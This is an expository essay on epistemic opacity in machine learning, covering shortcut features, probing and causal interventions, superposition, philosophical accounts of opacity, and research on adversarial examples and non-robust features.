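# Epistemic opacity in machine learning and the problem of knowing which patterns a model uses

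## Learned features and three ways a model can contain a pattern

A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to examples instead of written by a programmer. One common kind, the classifier, sorts inputs such as photographs into categories. Its builders choose the examples and the fitting procedure, and they can count how often the classifier is right, but they often cannot say which patterns it relies on. Philosophers discuss this kind of ignorance as epistemic opacity. A pattern here is any regularity in the data, whether or not anyone has noticed or named it.

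Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three pictures of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five answers included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. A third picture, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a classifier that detected grass and ignored the animal would do well on most cow pictures, because most cows in photographs stand on grass.

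Three photographs prove little, but Beery and her co-authors also ran a larger test with pictures from wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from some of the sites. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from sites it had never seen, though the species and region were the same. When they cropped every picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Removing the scenery helped a good deal, but the error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery cannot be the whole explanation.

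### How training produces features

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each point. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The network's parameters are the weights and other numbers in this arithmetic that, after training, stay the same for every picture. The numbers that the layers produce are activations, which differ from picture to picture. A neuron is one place in a layer where an activation appears.

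Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs disagree with the training labels (the answers people have attached to the examples) and low when they agree. The usual method is gradient descent, which works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated many thousands of times.

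The loss contains no term for whether a pattern is sensible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set this out with a definition that serves well here. A feature is a function that takes an input and gives back a number, measuring how strongly some pattern is present in it: how furry an image is, for instance, or how much grass it shows. Their simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up, and looks only at the sign of the total:

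C(x) = sign( b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … )

Here x is the picture, the f's are features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. A positive total means "cow" and a negative total means "not cow". The training label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else. The simplest loss they consider is minus the average of y times the total inside the brackets. Under this loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weight of a feature f in proportion to the average of y·f(x), which is the correlation between the feature and the training label, and no other property of the feature affects the change.

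Suppose a cow-shape feature takes the value +1 or −1 and matches the training label on 80% of the pictures, because cows are often half hidden or facing away. A grass feature matches it on 90%. The correlations are then 0.6 and 0.8. If half the pictures show cows and all weights start at zero, one training step leaves the two weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. The classifier then accepts a cow on grass, which scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, but rejects a cow on a beach, which scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Practical loss functions are more complicated, but with them too, a feature matters only insofar as it helps predict the label. Ilyas and his colleagues remark that people find tails and ears natural things to go by, but that a classifier has no such preference for them over other features that predict the label just as well.

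In this example a person chose the two features, and training determined only their weights. A deep network, meaning one with many layers, learns the features as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The last step of a deep network is often the weighted sum above, with the activations in the layer before it serving as the features. The parameters of all the earlier layers determine what those activations measure, and gradient descent sets those parameters too, so nobody specifies a feature such as "grass" or "horns".

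In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that if any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is one too, although it looks more like a mixture of two features. They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but were unwilling to because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might well detect some important chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. The broad definition would still count that structure as a feature.

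### In the data, encoded, or used

Someone who says that a cow classifier "has picked up on grass" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that grass and the label "cow" tend to occur together in the training pictures, which anyone can check by counting, without looking at the model. A stronger claim is that the model's activations encode grass, so that a person who saw only the activations could work out whether the picture contained any. Activations can encode grass in this sense even if the model doesn't use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not anything ever reads them. The strongest claim is that the model uses grass, meaning that its output depends on whether grass is there.

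Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern by changing the pattern, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. For example, they can cut a cow out of a photograph and paste it unchanged onto sand. Comparing ordinary pictures of animals in usual and unusual places is a weaker test, because those pictures also differ in other ways. One such collection, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, covers 45 kinds of animal and includes polar bears on grass. CLIP models, a family that matches images with text, do markedly worse on the pictures with unusual backgrounds. Yet *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for two of these models the gap, around 10% and 6%, hardly changed when the researchers isolated the animal from its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced most of one CLIP model's failures on the collection to confusion between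 similar categories. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is therefore a reason to run the controlled test, but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the background.

Researchers test whether a model encodes a property, such as the tense of a sentence, by using a probe, which is a second, usually small classifier. They freeze the original model, run many inputs through it, record its activations, and train the probe to predict the property from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract a fair amount of information from networks with random parameters, and that a powerful probe may memorise its examples. One remedy is to train the same probe on randomly assigned answers and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real property.

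The deeper limit is that researchers train the probe separately from the original model, which may not use the information the probe finds in its activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on past-tense pairs, so tense could not help distinguish one answer from another. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these past-tense models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

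Much of that information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and her colleagues started from random vectors instead, both figures dropped to about 61%, still equal and above chance. They then tried an artificial task, judging whether two strings begin with the same letter, and scattered the letter c at random through half the strings. Although the c was irrelevant to the answer, a probe could identify which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance.

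These experiments show that a model can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activations directly. A simple probe identifies a direction in activation space along which the property varies. Researchers can then delete the activations' component along this direction, leave the rest unchanged, and let the model finish its computation.

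Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small language models that complete strings of nested brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67 on the harder versions of the task). Deleting the depth information did not reduce the models' accuracy. The researchers then blocked each closing bracket from drawing on the opening bracket it had to match. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random position.

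Further interventions by the same researchers suggested that depth helps the model work out which earlier bracket to draw on, so it is safer to conclude from this result that the model can do without depth here than that it never uses depth. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold the same information in several places, in which case deleting one copy does not change the output. Deletion can also damage neighbouring information, and the output may then change because of that damage rather than because the model used what was deleted.

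Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth in a language model need not be the ones that drive its true-or-false answers. Some philosophers define representation partly in terms of use. Under Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a model represents a property only if it uses the information about that property in its task.

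### Superposition

Patterns are harder to identify because a single neuron often doesn't stand for a single pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of code and proper names, depending on the context. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

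An example with two neurons and three features shows how. On a graph, the horizontal axis is the activation of one neuron and the vertical axis is the activation of the other. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The arrow for grass points right, to (1, 0), the arrow for snow points up and left, to (−0.5, 0.87), and the arrow for sea points down and left, to (−0.5, −0.87). To store a picture, we start at the centre and move in the direction of each arrow in turn, by the amount of that feature in the picture. To read a feature back, we measure how far the resulting point lies along its arrow.

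A meadow puts the point at (1, 0). The reading is 1 for grass and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so a rule that turns negative numbers into zero recovers the features perfectly. For a meadow half under snow, adding the grass and snow arrows gives (0.5, 0.87), and both features now read 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it results from fitting three features into two dimensions. It matters little as long as the features seldom occur together.

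The horizontal neuron's value is 1 for grass and −0.5 for both snow and sea, so it responds to all three, and its value alone does not distinguish snow from sea. Turning the three arrows would not give each feature its own neuron, since at most one arrow can lie along an axis. The neurons are the axes that the network's design provides, and training need not line features up with them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds such arrangements on its own. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The loss was the sum of the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four,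 as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Three equally important and equally rare features are best stored as the triangle drawn above. Without the step that turns negatives into zero, interference always increased the loss by more than storing an extra feature reduced it, so no superposition appeared. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions makes room for far more features.

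The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that these models show strong superposition because their behaviour quantitatively matches a toy model's predictions. Eighteen months later, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons came to respond to several unrelated things even though there were enough neurons for each thing to have its own. Either way, listing what each neuron responds to is a poor way to find a network's features, so researchers have turned to other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which split the activity of a whole layer into many parts.

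### Training labels and nature's categories

The word "label" can mean the answer people attach to a training example or the name of a kind of thing. For example, "coyote" can be the answer attached to a photograph, but it is also the name of a kind of animal that presumably existed before anyone sorted photographs. A classifier trained on the answers has not necessarily been fitted to the kind. When Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature as one that correlates with the "true label", they mean only the answer paired with the input.

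The wildlife pictures show how much human choice goes into those answers. Experts sorted the images by hand, and between three and ten paid online workers then drew boxes around the animals in each one. Some of the fifteen classes are single species, such as "Coyote", and others are groups, such as "Bird". A further category, "empty", covers pictures with no animal, which occur because wind and warm air set off the cameras. When a frame was too dark or blurred to judge, biologists looked at clearer frames from the same sequence, so a training label could depend on evidence that was not in the picture.

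Gradient descent fits a model to whatever labels it is given. If the biologists had divided "Bird" into a dozen species, or put coyotes and bobcats together as "Predator", the same procedure would have run on the same photographs, but different features would have lowered the loss.

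## What epistemic opacity means

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. Philosophers took up epistemic opacity while studying computer simulations, which are programs that trace how a system such as the climate changes over time. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) traces the discussion back to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys called the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state epistemically opaque, because most of the steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification".

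### Humphreys's definitions

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, extended the idea to processes of any kind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if, at t, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Because the definition refers to a person and a time, a program can be opaque to its users but clear to its author, and can become opaque to her too once she forgets how it works. The relevant elements are those that matter for judging the result. Humphreys says only that they depend on the kind of process and that people may differ over them. One mathematician may count a step as part of a theorem's justification, while another finds it too trivial for the proof to need. Not knowing one relevant element is enough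 to make a process opaque to someone, so the plain definition is very easy to satisfy. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls it the weak sense and argues that opacity comes in degrees.

Essential opacity depends on what people are able to know, and by people Humphreys means real people with limited time. He dismisses as fantasy the suggestion that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without a computer.

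### A sum, a proof, a program and a network

A machine can add a million numbers in a fraction of a second. Humphreys lists speed among the reasons why people cannot follow a computation, but Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed does not matter, since people can examine a calculation after it has finished. At ten seconds an addition, one person could repeat the sum in about 116 days without sleep. The sum is opaque to her until she does, but not essentially opaque, because she is able to check it. A billion numbers would take her 317 years, though a team could divide the work. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Prony divided the calculation of large mathematical tables this way during the French Revolution. Each human calculator needed to understand only their own step, while a master mathematician could in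 principle check every step.

If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million, a schoolbook formula gives the total, 500,000,500,000, without any of the additions. Someone who has the formula can judge the machine's answer without knowing any of its steps. Humphreys allows for something similar in simulations, where the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations. Which elements of the process are relevant therefore depends partly on how else someone can check the result.

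Beisbart thinks the definition is unclear about this. If we treat the whole sum as one element, there is only one thing to know, and it is easy to know. If we treat each addition as an element, there are a million, but it is doubtful that each matters to someone who knows how the machine adds. He discusses a repair by Durán and Formanek, who treat a computation as an argument and call it opaque when nobody can check all of it by hand.

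Durán and Formanek's model case is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken used a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations each have a property the proof needs. No human could do this by hand in a reasonable time, so the proof is opaque in their sense, though this doesn't suggest that it contains a mistake. The philosopher Teller replied that the mathematicians did survey every configuration, with a computer's help. Whether the proof is opaque to them then depends on whether checking by computer counts as knowing.

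A competent programmer can work out what each line of an undocumented program does without learning why it is there. In an ordinary program, good notes would explain why, so the opacity is not essential. Creel discusses climate models, which programmers assemble over many years from separate models of the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and so on. To make the parts work together, the programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. Notes on a kludge would help less, because there might be little to record except that the model broke without it.

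If a neural network's developers have published every parameter, one could in theory print out every computation that leads from an input to an output, as Søgaard (2024) observes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. If the network has a billion weights and each takes part in one multiplication per picture, checking a single answer at ten seconds a multiplication would again take 317 years. By Durán and Formanek's standard, the network and the billion-number sum are equally opaque. But anyone who understands addition knows what the sum does, and there is no comparably short account of what the network does.

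Beisbart illustrates the difference with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp which earlier values made a later value high, or be able to say what would have happened if one of them had differed. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

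His example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can explain why the model produced that figure in the sense that they know the starting state, the equations they put in, and that the program solves those equations accurately enough. They would struggle to say how the figure would change if the model represented clouds differently. A cow classifier's output lacks even the first, easier kind of explanation, because nobody wrote any statements about cows or grass into the classifier.

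### Later divisions

Writers on artificial intelligence use "opacity" to mean several things. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that it can refer to a computation or a model, and to a property of a system or the situation of the person facing it.

Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper, *How the machine 'thinks'*, divides opacity by its source. As Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise it in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, companies or states may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to understand. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. The division is useful because the remedies differ. Publishing a network's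 parameters ends the secrecy and a course in machine learning teaches the skill, but neither makes the network smaller or simpler.

Creel argues that even skilled people with full access to a program may not know which algorithm it carries out, how the code carries it out, or what happened in a single run on particular hardware and data. Someone can know the algorithm without knowing how the code implements it, since programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways. Creel also points out that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. Gradient descent, whose rule fits on a page, may produce a procedure that nobody understands.

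Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, have considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to record, keeping only about 100 of the 600 million detected each second. They could know exactly how they trained such a network and still not know which collisions it would discard.

Florian Boge (2022) makes a similar distinction for deep networks between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. He holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity, so someone could have a complete account of the training and still not know what the network learned.

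Ratti (2026) reports in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later called this unknown content representational opacity and traced it to two features of a network's internal representations. The representations are implicit, so people must infer what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also distributed over many neurons, as in superposition. In most scientific models, by contrast, each variable stands for something in particular. Ratti gives the example of brain scans in psychiatry, where a psychiatrist who picks features by hand may choose the thickness of the cortex, but the features that a network constructs may have no clear meaning for a psychiatrist.

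### Which properties make a network opaque?

Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity and distinguishes two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters.

He starts with a small model that people find easy to understand, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. His starting models include a small decision tree, which is a nested set of if-then rules, and naive Bayes, which combines evidence from separate clues using probabilities that a person can work out by counting examples.

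| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values that vary smoothly, not in steps | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that need not change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Intermediate quantities with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches, one after another | No | Yes, if the order can affect the result |

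Size causes inference-opacity because nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested rules. It does not cause training-opacity, since a person can calculate each probability in a naive Bayes model from the data, whatever the model's size. Continuity causes neither kind of opacity, because a rule with cut-offs for height and age is easy to understand. People also cope with nonlinearity, for example when they pay a tax that starts above a certain income. On instrumentality, Søgaard compares a network's intermediate quantities to mass, which is the product of volume and density. He attributes any remaining difficulty to the number of quantities combined.

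Incrementality can make even a network with two parameters training-opaque, because the order of the batches can affect the final parameters and developers often keep no record of that order. Søgaard argues that incrementality has no bearing on inference-opacity, since someone picking parameters at random could, by coincidence, choose exactly those that training produced. The two networks would be identical and therefore equally inference-opaque, although only one had been trained.

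Søgaard proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but concedes that he has not proved size is the only cause of opacity. If he is right, making a network easier to understand means describing it with far fewer parameters. A network of a million parameters still has 50,000 after 95% are removed. A description short enough to read will probably get some of the network's behaviour wrong.

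Søgaard's treatment of instrumentality is less convincing. Physicists had already named mass and knew how to measure it. If a network multiplies two measurements and the product has no name, a person can follow the arithmetic without knowing what the product stands for. Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity doesn't clearly cover this ignorance, which is closer to what Humphreys meant by representational opacity.

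### Opacity in the learning process

Søgaard attributes training-opacity largely to missing records. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even researchers who have the code, the settings and all the training data often fail to understand why the weights develop as they do, or why training settles quickly in one case and never in another. They call this learning opacity and connect it with properties of complex systems in nature.

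One of these is sensitivity to starting conditions. A simple model of population growth uses the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

where xₙ is the size of the population in generation n, on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from 0.51, ten rounds lead to 0.530, while starting from 0.52 leads to 0.996. For neural networks, what matters most is the method of drawing the initial weights at random. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a change to one parameter of this method decided whether training settled at all, and another in which different methods led to test errors up to 12% apart. Meteorologists cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, but machine-learning researchers know their starting weights exactly. They lack the ability to foresee, even roughly, what a given choice will do before they run the training.

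Training also contains a feedback loop. Each weight's next update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights, so every update changes the next gradient. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have struggled to find a workable theory of how the weights in realistic networks develop, and have turned to experiments instead.

The last property is sensitivity to context, which for a network is its training data and their order. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, changing a single training image too slightly for the eye to notice reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

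They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. They also conclude that neither lack of access nor the limits of human minds cause it. Their evidence supports the claim about access, but the claim about human minds is harder to accept, because they measure understanding partly by what researchers can anticipate without exact calculation, and a better mind might anticipate more.

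### The objection that everything is opaque

By Humphreys's definition, nearly everything is opaque to somebody, so calling a neural network opaque seems to tell us little. Crooked Timber (2026) observes that many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us even when we can track their inputs and outputs, and that people who studied nature, the mind and society recognised such processes long ago. Markets are opaque in this sense too. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* quotes Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the number of people whose work supplies an ordinary labourer's needs "exceeds all computation". Scientists also rely on microscopes without understanding everything that happens inside them.

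Humphreys could accept most of this, because his claim was about what computers changed in science. He says that before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the path from a theory to its applications in a way that made the details inaccessible to humans. He leaves open whether users of an instrument must know how it works. If they do not need to, its inner workings are not relevant elements, and the instrument is not opaque to them in his sense. This reply preserves the definition, but it means that deciding whether a network is opaque requires first deciding what a person must know to trust it.

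Søgaard agrees that people are opaque but argues that networks are less so. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, and he suspects that they influenced her. Mary may be unaware of any such influence and may have forgotten her earlier patients' faces. A network's developers, by contrast, can read out every computation and keep the full training history. An experimenter could show Mary pairs of cases that differ only in the eyebrows, much as researchers test an image classifier by pasting a cow onto sand. But the experimenter could not delete the eyebrow information from her brain and then let her finish the diagnosis.

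Ratti argues that opacity hinders only some goals. In cancer research, biologists cannot turn a large machine-learning model into an explanation of how a tumour forms, but they can still use it to sort tumours into classes and check those classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. The term "opacity" is still meaningful even though almost everything is opaque to some degree, as long as its users say what is unknown, to whom, and for what purpose it matters.

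### Opacity about patterns

Boge's what-opacity stands in the way of knowing which patterns a model uses. Secrecy and lack of skill are not the main difficulty, since the question remains after developers have published everything and experts have studied it. Knowing how a model learned may suggest which patterns to look for, but how it learned is a separate question. Søgaard's trained network and its chance duplicate have the same parameters and therefore use the same patterns, though the duplicate was never trained. Stein and Raidl use the term "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model encodes. Knowing which patterns it encodes would not quite tell us which ones it uses, since a model can encode a pattern without using it.

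Being able to follow a model's reasoning does not settle the question either. Suppose a classifier's only rule is to answer "cow" whenever a picture's average greenness is above 0.4. Anyone can follow this rule and explain every answer, so the classifier is not inference-opaque. But nobody can tell from the rule whether the greenness in these photographs comes from grass, the season or a camera setting. To find out, someone would have to look at the photographs and ask how they were taken.

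## Patterns that predict well but that people cannot see

People can name greenness and see it in a photograph, but classifiers can also rely on patterns that nobody sees. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. A classifier may label a photograph of a dog correctly, then label it a cat after changes too small for a person to notice.

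Many researchers used to treat errors caused by small changes to a model's input as aberrations that came from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or from chance fluctuations in the training data. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that these changes alter patterns that help predict the training label.

### Features that a tiny change can reverse

Their argument rests on three definitions. In these, f is a feature, x is a picture and y is its training label, +1 or −1. They scale every feature to have average 0 and variance 1 over the data. E[…] is an average over the data, and δ is a change to the picture from a set of permitted small changes.

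- A feature is ρ-useful if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[ minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

The average in the first definition is the correlation between the feature and the label. The second definition takes this average after an attacker has made the permitted change to each picture that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. An attacker can therefore reverse the correlation between a non-robust feature and the label.

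Suppose pictures are made of 10,000 points. In pictures of cows, every point is on average 0.02 units brighter than normal, and in all other pictures it is 0.02 units darker. Each point's brightness also varies at random by about 1 unit, so nobody could see the difference. But averaging 10,000 points divides the random variation by 100, the square root of 10,000. The average brightness of a cow picture is then 0.02 units above normal, give or take 0.01, so checking whether a picture's average is above or below normal gives the right label about 98% of the time. This feature has a correlation of 0.89 with the label. An attacker who darkens every point of the cow pictures by 0.04 units, and brightens every point of the others by the same amount, changes the correlation to −0.89 but leaves the outline of the cow intact.

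Ordinary training does not distinguish between the outline and the average brightness, because relying on any useful feature lowers the loss. In adversarial training, researchers compute the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each picture, so relying on a feature that such an alteration can reverse raises the loss.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and his colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, to test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features.

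1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 training pictures.
2. They assigned each picture a target category. In one version of the experiment the target was random. In the other it was always the next category on the list, so that birds became cats and cats became deer.
3. They altered each picture in 100 small steps, each of which made the classifier more inclined to give the target as its answer.
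4. They replaced each picture's label with its target.
5. They trained a new classifier on the altered pictures and new labels, then tested it on untouched pictures with the ordinary labels.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers limited the total change to each picture to a straight-line distance of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 0.009 per number, less than 1% of the range. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

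Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 95.3% accuracy on the test pictures. The classifier trained with random targets reached 63.3%, and the one trained with fixed targets reached 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On a set of larger photographs, the three figures were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is the strongest evidence, although it is the lowest figure. With random targets, the visible features are unrelated to the new labels at first, but altering the pictures can create a slight correlation. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Nudging pictures towards "cat" might raise the values to 1.1 and −0.9, and nudging them towards "dog" might lower them to 0.9 and −1.1. A classifier could then learn to recognise cats in the ordinary way from that small difference. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple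 classifier on ten robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, so some of the 63.3% may come from visible features. With fixed targets it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

Fixed targets rule out this explanation because the visible features then consistently indicate the wrong answer. Every picture that looks like a cat has the label "deer", so a classifier that learned from appearances would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The actual classifier gave the right answer for 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted answer for only 16.2%. Ilyas and his colleagues repeated the procedure with alterations computed from an adversarially trained classifier, which should ignore non-robust features. The classifier trained on those pictures gave the right answer for 5.8% of the test pictures and the shifted answer for 65.5%.

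How strongly a classifier favours the invisible features depends on how the images are altered. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment. When he limited the total size of the change to 2.5, the classifier gave the right answer 33.2% of the time and the shifted answer 27.3% of the time. When he instead limited the change to each pixel value, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Accuracy was still well above guessing, but the visible features had more influence than the invisible ones.

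Nakkiran also points out that the experiment works in reverse. Someone could alter the training pictures invisibly, leave every label correct, and produce a classifier that gives a shifted answer 43.7% of the time, for example by calling cats birds. A person inspecting the training set would see nothing wrong.

Ilyas and his colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can explain its outputs in a way that is both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out part of what determined the answer.

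### Bugs, shortcuts or features

Some adversarial examples contain no predictive pattern. Nakkiran made them by altering a picture so that one classifier moved towards the wrong answer while ten others still classified it correctly. These pictures fooled the first classifier 99.3% of the time but a freshly trained one only 1.7% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples fooled a freshly trained one 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then trained a classifier on the altered pictures, with each class's label shifted to another class. It gave the right label 2.8% of the time and the shifted label 70.8% of the time, so it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed. Ilyas and his colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do.

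Nakkiran's deeper objection is that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that has the same value on every natural picture but the opposite value on every altered one. This function is useful and non-robust, even though nothing about the pictures themselves is fragile. We therefore learn nothing about CIFAR-10 from the fact that it has such features. Ilyas and his colleagues acknowledge that their definitions admit some contrived features and that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions express. That seems right, because a function contrived in this way would not have taught a new classifier to recognise natural pictures.

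Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond classifiers trained on labels. They compared training on labels with three methods that need none. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion it removes added noise. The researchers used all four methods to train some networks on pictures containing mainly robust features and others on pictures containing mainly non-robust ones. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with the same kind of network trained on ordinary pictures.

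On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a harder collection with 200 categories, the lowest ratio for robust features was 0.672. Non-robust features kept a ratio of 0.645 there for learning from labels but only 0.074 for contrastive learning. Li and her colleagues conclude that they are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. (A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well on the training and test data but fails where the intended pattern would hold.)

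The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The researchers built the non-robust set with a different method from the relabelling procedure. For each image, they took a randomly chosen picture, adjusted it until a classifier's last-layer activations matched those for a second picture, and gave it the second picture's label. The result still mostly looks like the first picture. A network that learns without labels will probably encode this visible scene, which has nothing to do with the label, rather than the faint adjustment. Its poor score is therefore compatible with the claim by Ilyas and his colleagues that the features predict labels.

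The study does weaken their account of why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. They had attributed this transfer to the features that different models learn from similar data. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks that learned in different ways, even when the design was the same. So the data alone do not determine which invisible features a network learns. A feature that exists only for one way of learning may be closer to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls an artifact, a regularity that a method of processing produces.

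### Superposition as a source of fragility

More recent work attributes the fragility to superposition, in which the directions of a network's features overlap. Suppose the direction for "cow" overlaps with those of 100 other features by 0.1 each. If an attacker increases each of the other features by only 0.05, the reading for "cow" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Few of these features occur together in natural pictures, so they add little to the reading for "cow".

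Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer, which increases superposition, generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected if those versions stored fewer overlapping features.

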